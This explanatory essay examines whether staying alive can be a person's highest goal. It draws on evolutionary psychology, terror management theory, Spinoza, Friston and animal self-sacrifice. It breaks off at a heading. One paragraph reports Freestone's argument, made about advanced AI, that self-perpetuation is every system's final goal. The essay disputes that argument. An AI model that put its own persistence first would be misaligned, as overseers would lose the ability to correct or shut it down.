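# Can staying alive be a person's highest goal? Self-continuation and the evolution of human motives

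## The goal of self-continuation and the argument against it

The goal of self-continuation is to go on existing. Nearly everyone wants this to some degree, and some people say they want it more than anything else. One argument from evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection, is that these people are mistaken about themselves. Our ancestors passed on their traits by reproducing, and staying alive mattered only as far as it helped them do that. On this view, the human mind has many separate wants and fears rather than a supreme goal of staying alive.

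Bryan Johnson, a tech entrepreneur who organises his daily life around slowing his own ageing, is a very clear case of the opposite conviction. *How Not to Die in 2025*, published by The Free Press, described him as having "a singular goal: never ending it". In Bankless' podcast interview *Bryan Johnson* (2025), he set out a moral philosophy called Don't Die, in which existence itself is "the highest virtue", ahead of profit, status and power. When one of the hosts asked why he doesn't want to die, Johnson said he had some cool things going on the next day and on Friday, and fun plans for the weekend. The other host asked whether he meant the individual's existence or humanity's, and he said he meant a combination of both.

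Johnson may be sincere, but it is hard to tell from these answers what he wants. If the weekend is his reason for staying alive, staying alive looks like a means to it. And if humanity's existence counts as well as his own, he could have to choose between them. What would have to be true of him for staying alive to be what he wants most?

### Wanting something for its own sake

To be a person's highest goal, staying alive would first have to be a terminal value, which is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person wants as a means to something else. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone who wants chocolate, and therefore wants to drive to the supermarket, and therefore wants the car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, they no longer have a reason to make the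 drive or get the keys. A rough test of whether someone wants a thing for its own sake is whether they would still want it if it no longer led to anything else.

Chains of this kind have to stop somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this with a questioner who keeps asking "What's good about that?" until the other person can only reply that it just is. The entry is about what is good, not what people want, but wants have the same structure. It also reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's long list of intrinsic goods, which begins with life and includes consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, friendship, beauty and freedom. So treating life as an end is not odd, but ranking it above everything else on the list is a much bigger step.

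Johnson's talk of Thursday and Friday doesn't settle whether survival is a terminal goal for him, because a person can want something both for itself and for what it brings. The chocolate test would settle it if someone could empty his calendar for good and ask whether he still wants to go on. But Johnson says that tomorrow always has something interesting in it, so for him the case never comes up. Bernard Williams called wants that themselves give a person a reason to stay alive "categorical desires." Asking Johnson directly may not help much either, since the AI Alignment Forum's entry on terminal values warns that people cannot fully introspect their own.

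### How high is the top?

A terminal value can still rank low. A top-level goal is a terminal value that outranks the others or from which the others derive. People who say that survival comes first could mean any of three claims, which differ a lot in strength.

The mildest is that survival carries the heaviest weight among several terminal values. One can write a person's overall valuation of an outcome as

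V = w₀S + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + …

where S is survival, the X's are the other things she wants for their own sake, and the w's are the weights. The claim is that w₀ is larger than any other single weight. (This presupposes a common scale on which to compare, say, a year of life with a friendship, which is already asking for a good deal.) She will give up a lot to live longer, but not everything, and several smaller goods together can still outvote survival.

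Absolute priority is far more demanding. No amount of anything else makes up for any loss in the chance of surviving, so other values matter only when the options offer the same chance. A person who lived like this would not cross a road for an ice cream, because crossing adds a tiny risk and no ice cream is good enough to justify it.

In another version of this goal, survival is the single source of all a person's other wants. She wants friends, music and money only because they help keep her alive, and would lose interest in any of them that stopped helping.

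The single-source claim implies absolute priority, because a person whose every want derives from survival has no independent want to weigh against it. Absolute priority in turn implies that survival has the heaviest weight. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, a musician might refuse ever to risk her life for music and still love music for itself. So an objection can refute the single-source claim without refuting the other two.

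The main exchange in the evolutionary literature was over terror management theory and whether self-preservation is the single source of human motives. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed the theory in 1986. According to the Ernest Becker Foundation's *Terror Management Theory*, humans, like all living things, are predisposed toward self-preservation, but only humans know that they will die, and they use shared cultural beliefs to manage the terror that follows. Buss (1997), in *Human Social Motivation in Evolutionary Perspective*, objected that the theory treats self-preservation as the "master motive" behind every system in the organism, and that no organism, including humans, can have such a motive.

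In the commentary just before Buss's in the same journal, Reuben Baron asked what motivates a mother who risks her life to save her child. Her act poses a problem for the single-source claim, and also for absolute priority if she understood the danger. It is much less of a problem for the claim that self-continuation has the heaviest weight. A mother who accepts a one-in-ten risk of dying to spare her child from near-certain death may still value her own life above the child's.

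### Four tests of coherence

The evolutionary argument ends in a claim about coherence, so that term also needs a definition. In the sense used here, a coherent goal passes four tests.

- It has definite content, so that there is a fact about which outcomes satisfy it. Someone fails this who wants "existence" to go on but has no view on whether a future with humanity alive and himself dead would count.
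- It ranks options consistently. Someone fails this who accepts an operation on hearing that 90 patients in 100 survive it, and refuses the same operation on hearing that 10 in 100 die.
- The person's mind implements it stably, so that it steers what she does from one day to the next. Someone fails this who puts survival first in the doctor's office and has lost sight of it by the time a friend offers a cigarette.
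- The person endorses it on reflection. Someone fails this who fights for every extra day out of panic and, when calm, wishes she cared less.

These tests are strict, and it isn't obvious that any human goal passes all four. The AI Alignment Forum entry describes people's terminal values as often contradictory, inconsistent and changeable. Anyone who wants to show that self-continuation in particular is a defective goal has to find a worse fault in it than these.

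### What a trait is for and what a person wants

Natural selection is the unguided process by which heritable traits become more common when their bearers leave more offspring than others do. LessWrong's *Adaptation executors* calls evolution a "historical-statistical macrofact" about which ancestors reproduced. Verbs such as "favour" are only shorthand for such facts.

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce. Buss defines it more narrowly, as a trait that repeatedly solved a specific problem of survival or reproduction over the history of the species. The argument will depend heavily on the word "specific".

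Biologists usually measure reproductive fitness as an expected number of offspring, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) defines it. Inclusive fitness is broader. It measures an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives weighted by relatedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* gives the biologist William Hamilton's condition, in simplified form, for help for kin to evolve: rb > c, where b is the benefit to the relative, c the cost to the helper, and r how closely the two are related. Since r = ½ for full siblings, a tendency that reduces its bearer's expected offspring by one can spread if it increases a full sister's by more than two, so this process gives no special weight to an individual's own survival.

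The evolutionary function of a trait is the effect that explains why the trait spread. A psychological goal is something a person wants. Buss (1990), in *Evolutionary Social Psychology*, separates the two using the example of sweat glands. They exist because people who had them out-reproduced people who did not, but they only cool the body and have no goal of increasing fitness. Other adaptations do involve wanting something, but not fitness itself. People fill up on fat, sugar and salt because they like the taste, not to spread their genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism makes a similar distinction about mother bears, which risk their lives to protect their cubs. One can describe that behaviour, and say whom it benefits, without supposing that the bear acts for the sake of the cubs.

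### The argument in five steps

With the terms in place, the argument against self-continuation as a highest goal goes like this.

1. Human minds execute adaptations. They run evolved mechanisms and do not calculate what would maximise fitness.
2. Selection favoured survival only as far as survival served reproduction.
3. Selection could therefore spread wants for survival correlates, which are things that went with staying alive in ancestral conditions, such as sweet food, freedom from pain or distance from a cliff edge. It may have had no means of installing a want for survival as such.
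4. These wants conflict with one another, and in new conditions they part from survival.
5. So self-continuation is not a coherent top-level human goal.

The first two premises are fairly well supported. For the first, Buss takes the term "adaptation executors" from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, and Yudkowsky (1999), in *The One Adaptation*, cites contraceptives as proof that people do not aim to maximise fitness. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* adds that people regularly trade inclusive fitness for other things they value. For the second, Buss points to the peacock's plumage, which uses energy and attracts predators but spread because it also attracts mates. The other side hardly disputes this premise. In its summary of terror management theory, the Ernest Becker Foundation refers to self-preservation "in the service of reproduction".

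The dispute begins with premise 3. In a 2005 passage quoted in Cognition and Culture's *Is terror management theory dying?*, Carlos Navarrete and Dan Fessler observed that Alaskan salmon with a drive for self-preservation would stay in the ocean during the breeding season, away from the grizzly bears along the streams. They thought a salmon may fear predators but almost certainly does not fear death. The human fears Buss describes follow the same pattern: snakes, spiders, darkness, heights and strangers. Each fear is a response to a particular danger, and none is a fear of death in general.

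Landau, Solomon and colleagues (2007), in *On the Compatibility of Terror Management Theory and Perspectives on Human Evolution*, replied that this reasoning is too strict. If staying alive is too broad a problem for selection to solve with an instinct, they argued, then so are talking and living with others, and there can be no language instinct or sociability instinct either. This is a fair objection to the claim that selection can never produce anything general. However, it does not show that selection produced a general desire to survive, which is why premise 3 includes the word "may".

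In support of premise 4, Buss notes that more people fear snakes than cars, although in modern surroundings cars kill and injure far more people. Appetite for fast food shows a similar mismatch. Survival can also conflict with its correlates. Someone who puts off a painful operation, for example, avoids pain, which used to go along with survival, but now puts their survival at risk.

### The gap before the conclusion

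Suppose all four premises are true. The conclusion still does not follow, for several reasons that have little to do with one another.

Buss moves rather quickly from the claim that survival is secondary to reproduction in evolution to the conclusion that it cannot be the master motive. If it is a mistake to infer a person's goals from the functions of her traits, it is equally a mistake to infer the ranking of her goals from the ranking of those functions. The salmon example suggests a way to connect the two rankings. An animal born with an absolute priority on survival would avoid every dangerous or exhausting act that breeding requires, and would leave few descendants. That is a decent argument against absolute priority, and against the single source, as inborn features of a mind. It is a weak argument against an inborn heaviest weight, because an animal can value its own life very highly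 and still breed.

People also have wants that are not inborn. Buss himself thinks some mental mechanisms are probably relatively general, including induction and the ability to see how means relate to ends, though he expects people to use them for particular purposes such as finding mates and making friends. Yudkowsky goes much further and sets reasoning apart from every other adaptation. Someone with these abilities can notice that food, painlessness and a safe distance from cliffs all tend to keep her alive, and she might come to want staying alive directly. Premise 3 is about what selection could install, not what a person can work out or pick up from other people. It also describes the species, while Johnson is making a claim about himself.

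Premise 4 also bears on only some of the coherence tests. Conflict among wants doesn't rule out a highest goal. The weights of wants matter only when the wants conflict, and a person who overrides her dread of the operation because she wants to live is acting as she would if survival were her top-level goal. If she regularly gives in to the fear, that is evidence against stable implementation. But the premise doesn't show that the goal lacks definite content, and a person could know all about the origins of her fears and still endorse the goal on reflection.

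Finally, the argument may prove too much. Natural selection presumably did not give people a desire to prove theorems, and the desires that lead people into mathematics (curiosity, the desire for status, the pleasure of a solved puzzle) conflict as other desires do. Yet some mathematicians seem to arrange their lives around proving theorems. If coming from a patchwork of desires is enough to make a goal incoherent, their goal is incoherent too, and so is nearly everything else people live for. A defender of the argument can accept this, but then the argument applies to human goals in general and gives no special reason to doubt the person who wants most of all to stay alive.

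## Adaptation-executors and fitness-maximisers

The first premise is that human minds run evolved mechanisms rather than work out what would maximise their fitness. Most of the case for it comes from the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides. Their opponents were other evolutionists, who explained people's present behaviour by its effect on how many descendants they leave now. One of them, Austin Hughes, wrote in 1987 that humans can read their social situation, determine with reasonable certainty which behaviour would maximise their inclusive fitness, and adopt it. If Hughes was right, people have something very like an inborn top-level goal, which is to maximise inclusive fitness rather than to stay alive.

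### From past averages to present cues

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that the conditions a person meets in life cannot have shaped her genes, because she has had them all since conception and the selection that produced them was over by then. Those conditions can still affect which genes become more common in future generations. If her behaviour suits her circumstances, it is because she has mechanisms that suited past circumstances and the present happens to resemble the past in the relevant way.

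Whether a gene spreads depends on its average effect across many lives. A gene that made people wary after dark, for example, would have gained its carriers nothing on most nights, and perhaps made them miss a meal, but on a few nights it would have saved them from an ambush. It would have spread if the gains outweighed the losses over all those nights together. Tooby and Cosmides call the weighted composite of such conditions the environment of evolutionary adaptedness. They insist that it is a statistical summary, not a place or a period, and that each adaptation has its own. Recent history counts for little in it, since by their reckoning the last 500 generations, roughly the time since farming began, matter a hundredth as much as the last 50,000.

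A mechanism can respond only to what the body can detect. Nobody can detect fitness at the moment of acting, because it depends on births that may be decades away. Nobody can detect an ambush in the dark until it is too late either, but darkness is easy to detect and used to go with ambushes, so wariness in the dark helped people avoid them. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, similarly argues that no evolved mechanism for sexual attraction can detect a woman's age directly, only visible features that reliably went with age.

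The clearest case of a mechanism following its cue comes from the Israeli kibbutzim. People tend to lose sexual interest in anyone they spent early childhood with. For most of human history those companions were mainly siblings, so the loss of interest prevented inbreeding. On the kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another, although nothing made them unsuitable partners. The old mechanism and the new nursery arrangements are enough to explain this avoidance, so there is no need to invent a story in which it raises fitness, though Tooby and Cosmides point out that one always could.

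Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, concluded that organisms are "adaptation-executers", not fitness-maximisers. Selection, they wrote, cannot "see" an individual in a specific situation and adjust her behaviour to it. Their example is a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. The useful question is what mechanisms for liking salt people have, if any, and how those mechanisms matched the body's need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. It is a mistake to ask how Susan is increasing her fitness by salting her eggs.

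### The taste for sugar

A want can be many steps removed from its evolutionary function. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* gives the example of an animal that eats sugary food in autumn, stores the energy as fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has offspring in summer. An animal without language or much foresight could never work out this sequence, but it only needs to like the taste and learn where to get more.

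The same liking now often does harm in a world of soft drinks and cheap biscuits. As Symons says, the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it is currently adaptive, because "adaptation" refers to the trait's history.

Saccharin separates the desire for sweetness from its function almost completely. It has the sweetness that used to signal nutritional value, without the nutrition. People who put it in their coffee usually know this, and may have chosen it for that reason. Knowing that saccharin supplies no energy, survival or grandchildren doesn't spoil the taste for them, as it ought to if those were what they wanted from sweetness.

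Symons gives a harsher example from Robert Bailey's fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both recent arrivals, with obvious and devastating effects on their health. Bailey knew Efe who would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk home the same day for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers passed up food and goods to get the drugs. Among the men, smokers tended to be poorer, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives. These are correlations within one population, so we can't tell from them exactly how many fewer children anyone had because of smoking. But the behaviour is very hard to see as a sensible plan for either reproducing or staying alive. It makes sense if the drugs act directly on reward mechanisms that evolved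 without them.

### Could a mind have fitness as its goal?

Tooby and Cosmides also make the much stronger claim that a goal like "maximise your fitness" is "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system". They allow that some evolved mechanisms work by seeking goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant.

In their 1990 paper, Tooby and Cosmides argue that an all-purpose fitness-maximiser is "simply not coherent". A decision rule must use some cue, and a cue is useful only if it goes with some outcome more often than chance. If nine sweet plants in ten are nourishing in one environment, "eat what is sweet" is a good rule there, but it is deadly in an environment where nine in ten are poisonous. An all-purpose rule would have to give the best result in every possible environment. For each environment in which sweetness goes with food, there is another in which it goes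 with poison, so across all of them sweetness carries no information, and neither does any other cue. A rule that can use no cue can only choose at random, which doesn't maximise fitness in any environment. Learning doesn't solve the problem, because a learner also needs cues to tell success from failure.

The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that no device could succeed in every possible world, and having a goal doesn't require that. A doctor can aim to cure her patients although some conceivable diseases would defeat any treatment. Likewise, a man who has read Hamilton could decide to maximise his inclusive fitness, donate sperm at every clinic that would take it, and give his savings to his nieces. Fitness would be his goal even though he would get a good deal wrong.

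In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky argues that a creature that wanted only to reproduce is possible in principle. It wouldn't need a separate drive to eat, because it would know that starving animals leave no offspring. He gives historical reasons why evolution didn't produce such a creature. No one had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. Brains that learn from rewards existed for millions of years before brains that could reason about distant consequences, and when such reasoning appeared, animals used it to get the things they already found rewarding. Replacing all those rewards with a single reproductive goal would have required many coordinated changes at once, and selection works through small changes.

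This is a better explanation than incoherence for why people don't live for their inclusive fitness. The argument needs nothing more, because Premise 1 is only about human minds, not every possible mind.

### Putting survival in the place of fitness

Hardly anyone claims to live for inclusive fitness, so premise 1 matters here only if something similar holds for survival. Yudkowsky thinks it does: "No quality is valued, not even survival, except insofar as it increases reproductive fitness". This restates premise 2, using "valued" as a metaphor. He adds that an animal with steel skin would have gained nothing in evolutionary terms if the skin reduced its reproductive capacity by one per cent.

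The argument about cues also applies to survival. A person can tell that she is alive now, but she cannot observe her chance of being alive in ten years, just as she cannot observe how many grandchildren she will have. She has to rely on cues, and any cue that indicates safety in one environment could indicate danger in another. So no mechanism could maximise survival in all possible environments. The point about averages applies too, since a fear could spread because it saved lives overall, even if it killed some of the people who had it.

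An animal that eats something bad and recovers can learn to avoid it, but an animal can't learn from its own death. Its knowledge of fatal dangers has to come from inherited fears, near misses or others. Without any of these, people stay calm even when their lives are at risk. Carbon monoxide, for example, has no smell, so a sleeping family will breathe it without alarm. Household gas leaks don't trigger an inborn response either, so gas companies add a bad smell that does.

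People may fail to pursue inclusive fitness because they lacked the concept until about a century ago, but a missing concept can't explain a failure to pursue survival. Adults everywhere know what it is to be alive and that people die. They have been able to think about their own continued life, and plan for it, for at least as long as there have been written records. So the argument rules out an inborn device that calculates how to stay alive in any circumstances, but leaves open that a person could have the idea of staying alive and want it more than anything else.

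### Executing instructions and aiming at a result

A common objection to the contrast is that a chess program only executes instructions, yet it obviously plays to win. "Executing" describes how the program works, while "playing to win" explains why it makes its moves. Perhaps organisms execute adaptations and maximise fitness in the same way.

A typical chess program looks some moves ahead, scores each resulting position, and picks the move that leads to the best one. Most of the score comes from rough signs of a good position, such as having more pieces. But the program ranks checkmate above everything else, so it will give up its queen, which it normally protects, when the sacrifice forces mate. The program counts as playing to win because it pursues checkmate even when the rough signs favour another move.

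The comparison with chess fails here because people's wants don't give way to fitness like this, as the use of contraceptives shows. Tooby and Cosmides mention that the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, averaged more than ten children per family, yet their reproductive success attracted little interest and few imitators.

Survival is a more plausible top-level goal than fitness. When someone overrides her dread of an operation because she wants to live, she sets the fear aside much as a chess player sacrifices a queen to win. If her other wants regularly gave way to survival too, it would be fair to say she was aiming at it, even though evolved mechanisms produced every step of her thinking. So showing that people are adaptation-executors isn't enough to rule out a top-level goal of survival; we also have to find out which of their wants give way to which.

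### Animals as if they were maximisers

Behavioural ecologists, who study how animals' behaviour fits their surroundings, offer a more practical objection. They often assume that an animal maximises its fitness, work out what it should then do, and find that it does roughly that. Why deny that animals are fitness-maximisers if the assumption predicts their behaviour?

Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, sets out the analogy behind this practice. In economics, an agent chooses the action A, from those available, that has the highest utility u(A), where utility is a measure of how strongly the agent prefers it. In biology, selection favours the trait F, from those available, that has the highest fitness w(F):

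- economic choice: maximise u(A) over the available actions
- natural selection: maximise w(F) over the available traits

Schulz quotes the philosopher Samir Okasha, who uses this parallel as a method, and William Cooper, who treats expected utilities as internal constructs that tend to track fitness. Animals that prefer what is good for their fitness will tend to choose it, and if such preferences are heritable, they will spread. Red knots, which are wading birds, seem to balance eating now against finding out where else there is food. If that choice gives them the highest fitness, it is reasonable to suspect that selection is responsible.

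Schulz has doubts about how far this goes. In a species with culture, a preference for whatever is popular or entertaining can spread even if it reduces fitness. The two kinds of maximising also work differently. An ideal economic agent compares all the available actions and takes the best, whereas selection accumulates small improvements and can stop at a design that is better than similar designs but much worse than a very different one. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that population geneticists tend to distrust the idea that selection maximises fitness, although other biologists still commonly say that organisms behave as if they were trying to maximise it. Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project is one attempt to reconcile the two sides, by connecting changes in gene frequencies with the choice of an optimal strategy.

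Even if that project succeeded completely, we would be no closer to knowing what animals want. Take a small bird in January that will not breed until spring. Until then, surviving the winter is the best thing it can do for its fitness, so a model in which it maximises fitness and one in which it maximises survival will predict much the same feeding. Both models may be accurate even if the bird has neither goal and is simply hungry. Tooby and Cosmides themselves do not object to talk of fitness-maximisers as a way of generating hypotheses, provided nobody mistakes it for a description of the animal.

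They give a similar answer to the fact that humans have reproduced so successfully. The population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, so in a sense people have behaved very adaptively. But better food production and public health may account for all of that growth, and any number of mechanisms could have stopped contributing to fitness without the growth revealing it.

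### Planning as an adaptation

Richard Alexander and Paul Turke, two of Tooby and Cosmides's opponents, suggested that conscious planning may itself be an adaptation that lets people imagine the future, compare courses of action and choose the one that serves their fitness. People who planned this way would be executing an adaptation and pursuing a goal at the same time.

Tooby and Cosmides accept that planning evolved and that it has let humans live in places where they otherwise couldn't. But they argue that a planner needs a goal and a way to recognise when it has been reached. Since people can't observe fitness when they act, evolved planning must start from goals they can recognise, such as a good meal or sexual satisfaction. People can then find ways to reach these goals without the reproductive benefit that once came with them, as when they use saccharin to get a sweet taste without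 the calories.

That argument is convincing about fitness but less so about survival, because people can easily recognise being alive. Tooby and Cosmides do say that a planner's goals and cues "must ultimately derive" from relationships in the ancestral environment, but goals and cues can derive from those relationships without resembling them. A person who has noticed what her separate fears have in common can plan against death itself, for example by reading accident statistics, which are also cues, though not inherited ones.

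So a general goal of survival would most likely come from planning. Whether natural selection could also have made the goal inborn depends on how evolved desires for ends compare with evolved desires for means. Biologists have studied this comparison with formal models.

### Was fitness ever the target?

The claim that selection "aimed" at fitness and produced people who want other things also has a problem. Suppose a breeder keeps 100 moths, half of them pale and half dark. She prefers pale moths, so she lets all of them breed but only half of the dark ones, and each moth that breeds leaves two offspring. On average, a pale moth then has a fitness of 2 and a dark moth a fitness of 1, and the next generation is two-thirds pale. The breeder was aiming at paleness, and the fitness figures measure how strongly she selected for it, so it would be odd to say that she was aiming at fitness.

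The arithmetic is the same when birds, rather than a breeder, do the selecting by eating the moths they can see. In England's industrial cities, soot darkened the surfaces on which peppered moths rested, and dark moths became common. When the air grew cleaner, pale ones became common again. One can describe this as selection for dark colouring and then for pale colouring, with fitness measuring its strength in both periods. Selection also spread many particular traits that people still have, including a fondness for children and a liking for sweet food. On this view, fitness was never a target that evolution set and humans missed.

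The comparison between breeder and birds isn't perfect. The breeder chose a colour, and fitness followed from her choice. With the birds, the effect on survival and reproduction explains why the favoured colour changed, so there is some reason to treat reproduction as more basic than any shade of wing. In either case, a desire to go on living could, like a fondness for children, be a trait that spread because of its effects. Whether it did is a question about human history and psychology.

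### Does everything alive aim at persisting?

Some thinkers have gone to the opposite extreme from Tooby and Cosmides and held that every living thing's aim is to persist. The best-known version is in Baruch Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677). Spinoza argued that nothing contains anything that could destroy it, so destruction always comes from outside. Each thing therefore resists whatever would destroy it and strives, as far as it can, to go on being what it is. He called this striving *conatus* and identified it with the thing's essence. He held that human desire is the same striving accompanied by consciousness.

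If that were right, self-continuation would be everyone's top-level goal whether they knew it or not. But the first step looks false. A lit candle burns itself out, and Pacific salmon die after spawning through changes in their own bodies. The next step is also doubtful. A pebble may contain nothing that would destroy it, but it lasts a very long time without making any effort to. If "striving" covers the pebble, the word no longer refers to wanting, and Spinoza needs a further reason to count human wants as striving.

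The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle gives a similar idea a mathematical form. Living bodies keep to a narrow range of states: human body temperature stays near 37°C, and fish stay in water. Let p(s) be the probability of a sensory state s for a given kind of creature. The "surprise" of that state is −ln p(s), which is very large for a fish on a riverbank. An organism can't calculate its surprise directly, but it can reduce a related quantity, the free energy F:

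F = −ln p(s) + D

Here D measures the gap between the organism's internal estimate of what is causing its sensations and the best possible estimate. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise, and an organism that keeps F low keeps its surprise low too. Friston claims that anything that maintains itself as a distinct thing will behave as if it were minimising F.

This is another "as if" description, and it applies to bacteria as well as to people. It also differs from a drive to live as long as possible. The states typical of a Pacific salmon include swimming upriver, spawning and dying. A salmon that never returned to the river might live longer, but its behaviour would be very surprising by this measure.

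Freestone argues in *There is only one goal or drive* that self-perpetuation is the final goal of living things, and that feeding, signalling and mating are instrumental to it. He was writing about whether an advanced AI would protect itself, and he reversed the usual view, in which self-preservation would be a means to whatever task its programmers had set. His reasoning is that a thing that doesn't put its own persistence first will disappear before it can achieve anything else. He admits that this is "tautological", since what fails to last doesn't last, but thinks it hard to deny.

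Freestone's claim is hard to deny, but it doesn't support the conclusion he draws from it. A driver needs fuel to get anywhere, but that doesn't make fuel the purpose of every journey. Similarly, an organism can achieve other things without putting survival first, as long as it survives for long enough, which for a salmon means until it has spawned. Freestone also believes that, strictly speaking, goals are an illusion, in humans as well as in bacteria, so someone who says that survival is what she really wants can't easily rely on his claim.

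The problem gets worse when we ask what perpetuates itself. Freestone says in a footnote that it is the body within a lifetime and the genes in the long run. These have different requirements, and a mother who risks her life for her child may be helping her genes continue while endangering her body. When a reader objected that many people want sex without wanting offspring, Freestone answered that humans would start to disappear if enough people lived that way. That is true of the population, but it doesn't answer the objection, which was about what people want.

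Biologists have faced a similar tautology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the old complaint that if "the fittest" simply means those that leave the most offspring, saying that the fittest leave the most offspring explains nothing. One remedy, which Symons takes from Grafen, is to define fitness as the number of offspring that a given design of animal will leave on average. The claim can then be informative, because one can examine the design separately from the results. A sharp-eyed animal may be struck by lightning and leave no young, but its eyes were still good. Likewise, anyone who claims that everything aims at persisting has to identify something in the organism, apart from the fact that it has lasted, that makes it aim at lasting. Ayn Rand's argument from the conditions of life to a standard of value has to meet a related demand, though hers is about what living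 things ought to pursue.

"What persists is what we find" has some bearing on wants, since a heritable desire that regularly kills people before they have children will be rare. But this filter acts on lineages more than on individuals. Everyone alive descends from ancestors who all reproduced, and almost all of them are dead. Hunger, pain, fear of heights and love of children would have been enough to get them through the filter, whether or not any of them wanted to go on existing for its own sake.

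## Survival and genetic fitness

Premise 2 is that selection favoured survival only as far as survival served reproduction. Al-Shawaf, Zreik and Buss, in *Thirteen Misunderstandings About Natural Selection*, defend it with two imaginary genes. One lets an animal live to 100 but makes it infertile. The other kills the animal at 25, after it has had several young. Only the second gene will appear in the next generation. They conclude that when survival and reproduction conflict, reproduction "invariably" wins.

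This is right for an animal that must choose between a long life and having any young at all, but few animals face that choice. An animal that stays alive can usually breed again, so if it dies it loses the young it would have had later. Selection favours a fatal act only if the act leads to more young than are lost. How much premise 2 reduces the importance of survival therefore depends on how often, and at what ages, fatal acts meet that condition.

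### Animals that die to breed

Pacific salmon hatch in rivers, grow up at sea and swim back upriver to spawn. A male sockeye uses up nearly all his fat and a third of his body protein on the journey and in spawning, then dies. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero-Gómez, 2026) classifies this death as programmed, though it looks like exhaustion, and a surge of the stress hormone cortisol plays a part in it.

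Their explanation is that the migration is so long and dangerous that a salmon that saved some of its energy would probably not live to make the trip again, so it does better to put everything into breeding the first time. Comparisons with the salmon's relatives support this. Freshwater relatives that migrate only short distances breed repeatedly and lay smaller eggs, while the species with the longest and riskiest migrations have the largest bodies and eggs and breed once.

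Eric Charnov and William Schaffer devised a simple model of the trade-off between survival and reproduction. Suppose an egg has a chance C of becoming a breeder by next season, and an adult that limits its breeding effort has a chance P of surviving to breed again. Breeding once and dying is the better strategy if it yields more than P/C extra eggs. If one egg in 1,000 becomes a breeder and half of the adults that limit their effort survive, breeding once must yield more than 500 extra eggs. If a dangerous river cuts those adults' chance of survival to one in 20, the threshold falls to 50.

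Natural selection can also favor an early death in animals that make no dangerous journey. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate for a few days when they are about 11 months old, and each copulation lasts 12 to 14 hours. All of them die within two or three weeks, unless they have been castrated. Females live in the same places and share the males' nests, yet they can live for two years and breed twice, so Fisher and Salguero-Gómez reject the idea that the surroundings would soon have killed the males anyway. They think the cause is competition between the sperm of rival males, which favors extreme effort.

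Breeding once and then dying is fairly rare among animals, although Al-Shawaf and colleagues describe it as common in nature. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez found reports of it for about 5,000 of the million or so named animal species, or 0.5 per cent. Most animals keep enough energy in reserve to survive breeding. One Antarctic sea star broods its young for months, running down its energy stores, and then takes two years to build up enough reserves to breed again. One could equally say that survival usually takes priority over any single attempt at breeding. Premise 2 still holds in these cases, because the animal's later young made its caution worthwhile.

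### The redback's somersault

The male Australian redback spider is the most famous case of an animal that seems to help in its own death. A few seconds after copulation begins, the male somersaults and lands with his abdomen above the female's fangs. In about 65 per cent of matings, she eats him while he is still transferring sperm.

*Sexual selection for male sacrifice in the Australian redback spider* (Andrade, 1996) describes two ways in which being eaten by his mate can help a male father more young. Andrade gave females two males in succession and used genetic markers to identify the fathers of the young, according to a textbook passage in Zuihitsu's *Redback Spiders and the Meaning of Life*. Males that the female ate copulated for longer and fertilised more eggs than males that survived. Females that had eaten their first mate were also more likely to reject the next one. Andrade's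 laboratory at the University of Toronto Scarborough says that, overall, males that are eaten have double the paternity of survivors.

The evidence for longer copulation is better than the evidence about later suitors. Boisseau, Wilder and Barry (2016), in *Sexual and nonsexual cannibalism have different effects on offspring performance*, introduced a new male to each of 55 mated females and found that those that had eaten their mate were no less receptive than the others. The researchers watched the females' posture and aggression for 15 minutes and did not let them mate again, so the study doesn't directly repeat Andrade's experiment. It still makes the second advantage less certain.

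A male redback who could expect several more mates would gain more paternity by surviving than by being eaten, even though being eaten doubles his paternity from that mating. *Risky mate search and male self-sacrifice in redback spiders* (Andrade, 2003) reports field observations showing that more than 80 per cent of males die without finding even one mate. Suppose a survivor has a one-in-five chance of finding another female, and count his paternity from an ordinary mating as 1. His expected paternity is then 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 if he survives and 2 if he is eaten. Andrade's own analysis also favoured sacrifice, even assuming that males stay fertile for life.

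Survival does benefit the male, but only for a short time. A female has two sperm stores and he can fill only one each time they mate, so if he dies after the first mating he may lose half the paternity to a rival. During courtship his abdomen develops a constriction that helps him survive the first bites and mate again.

In *Crossing experiments suggest a simple genetic basis of complex male self-sacrifice phenotypes*, Uludağ, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) studied how such behaviour is inherited. They crossed redbacks with the katipo, a New Zealand species that split from them about 100,000 years ago and doesn't somersault. They then mated the hybrid daughters with males of each species and filmed the grandsons. In one group 31 of 55 males somersaulted, and in the other 18 of 49 did, which is consistent with a single location on the X chromosome controlling the behaviour. Elaborate self-sacrifice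 may therefore need very little genetic change to appear or disappear.

Redback males also somersault for katipo females, although nobody has seen a katipo eat a somersaulting male. The male is carrying out an evolved behavior, not acting on a wish to die for his offspring.

### When dying for a relative pays

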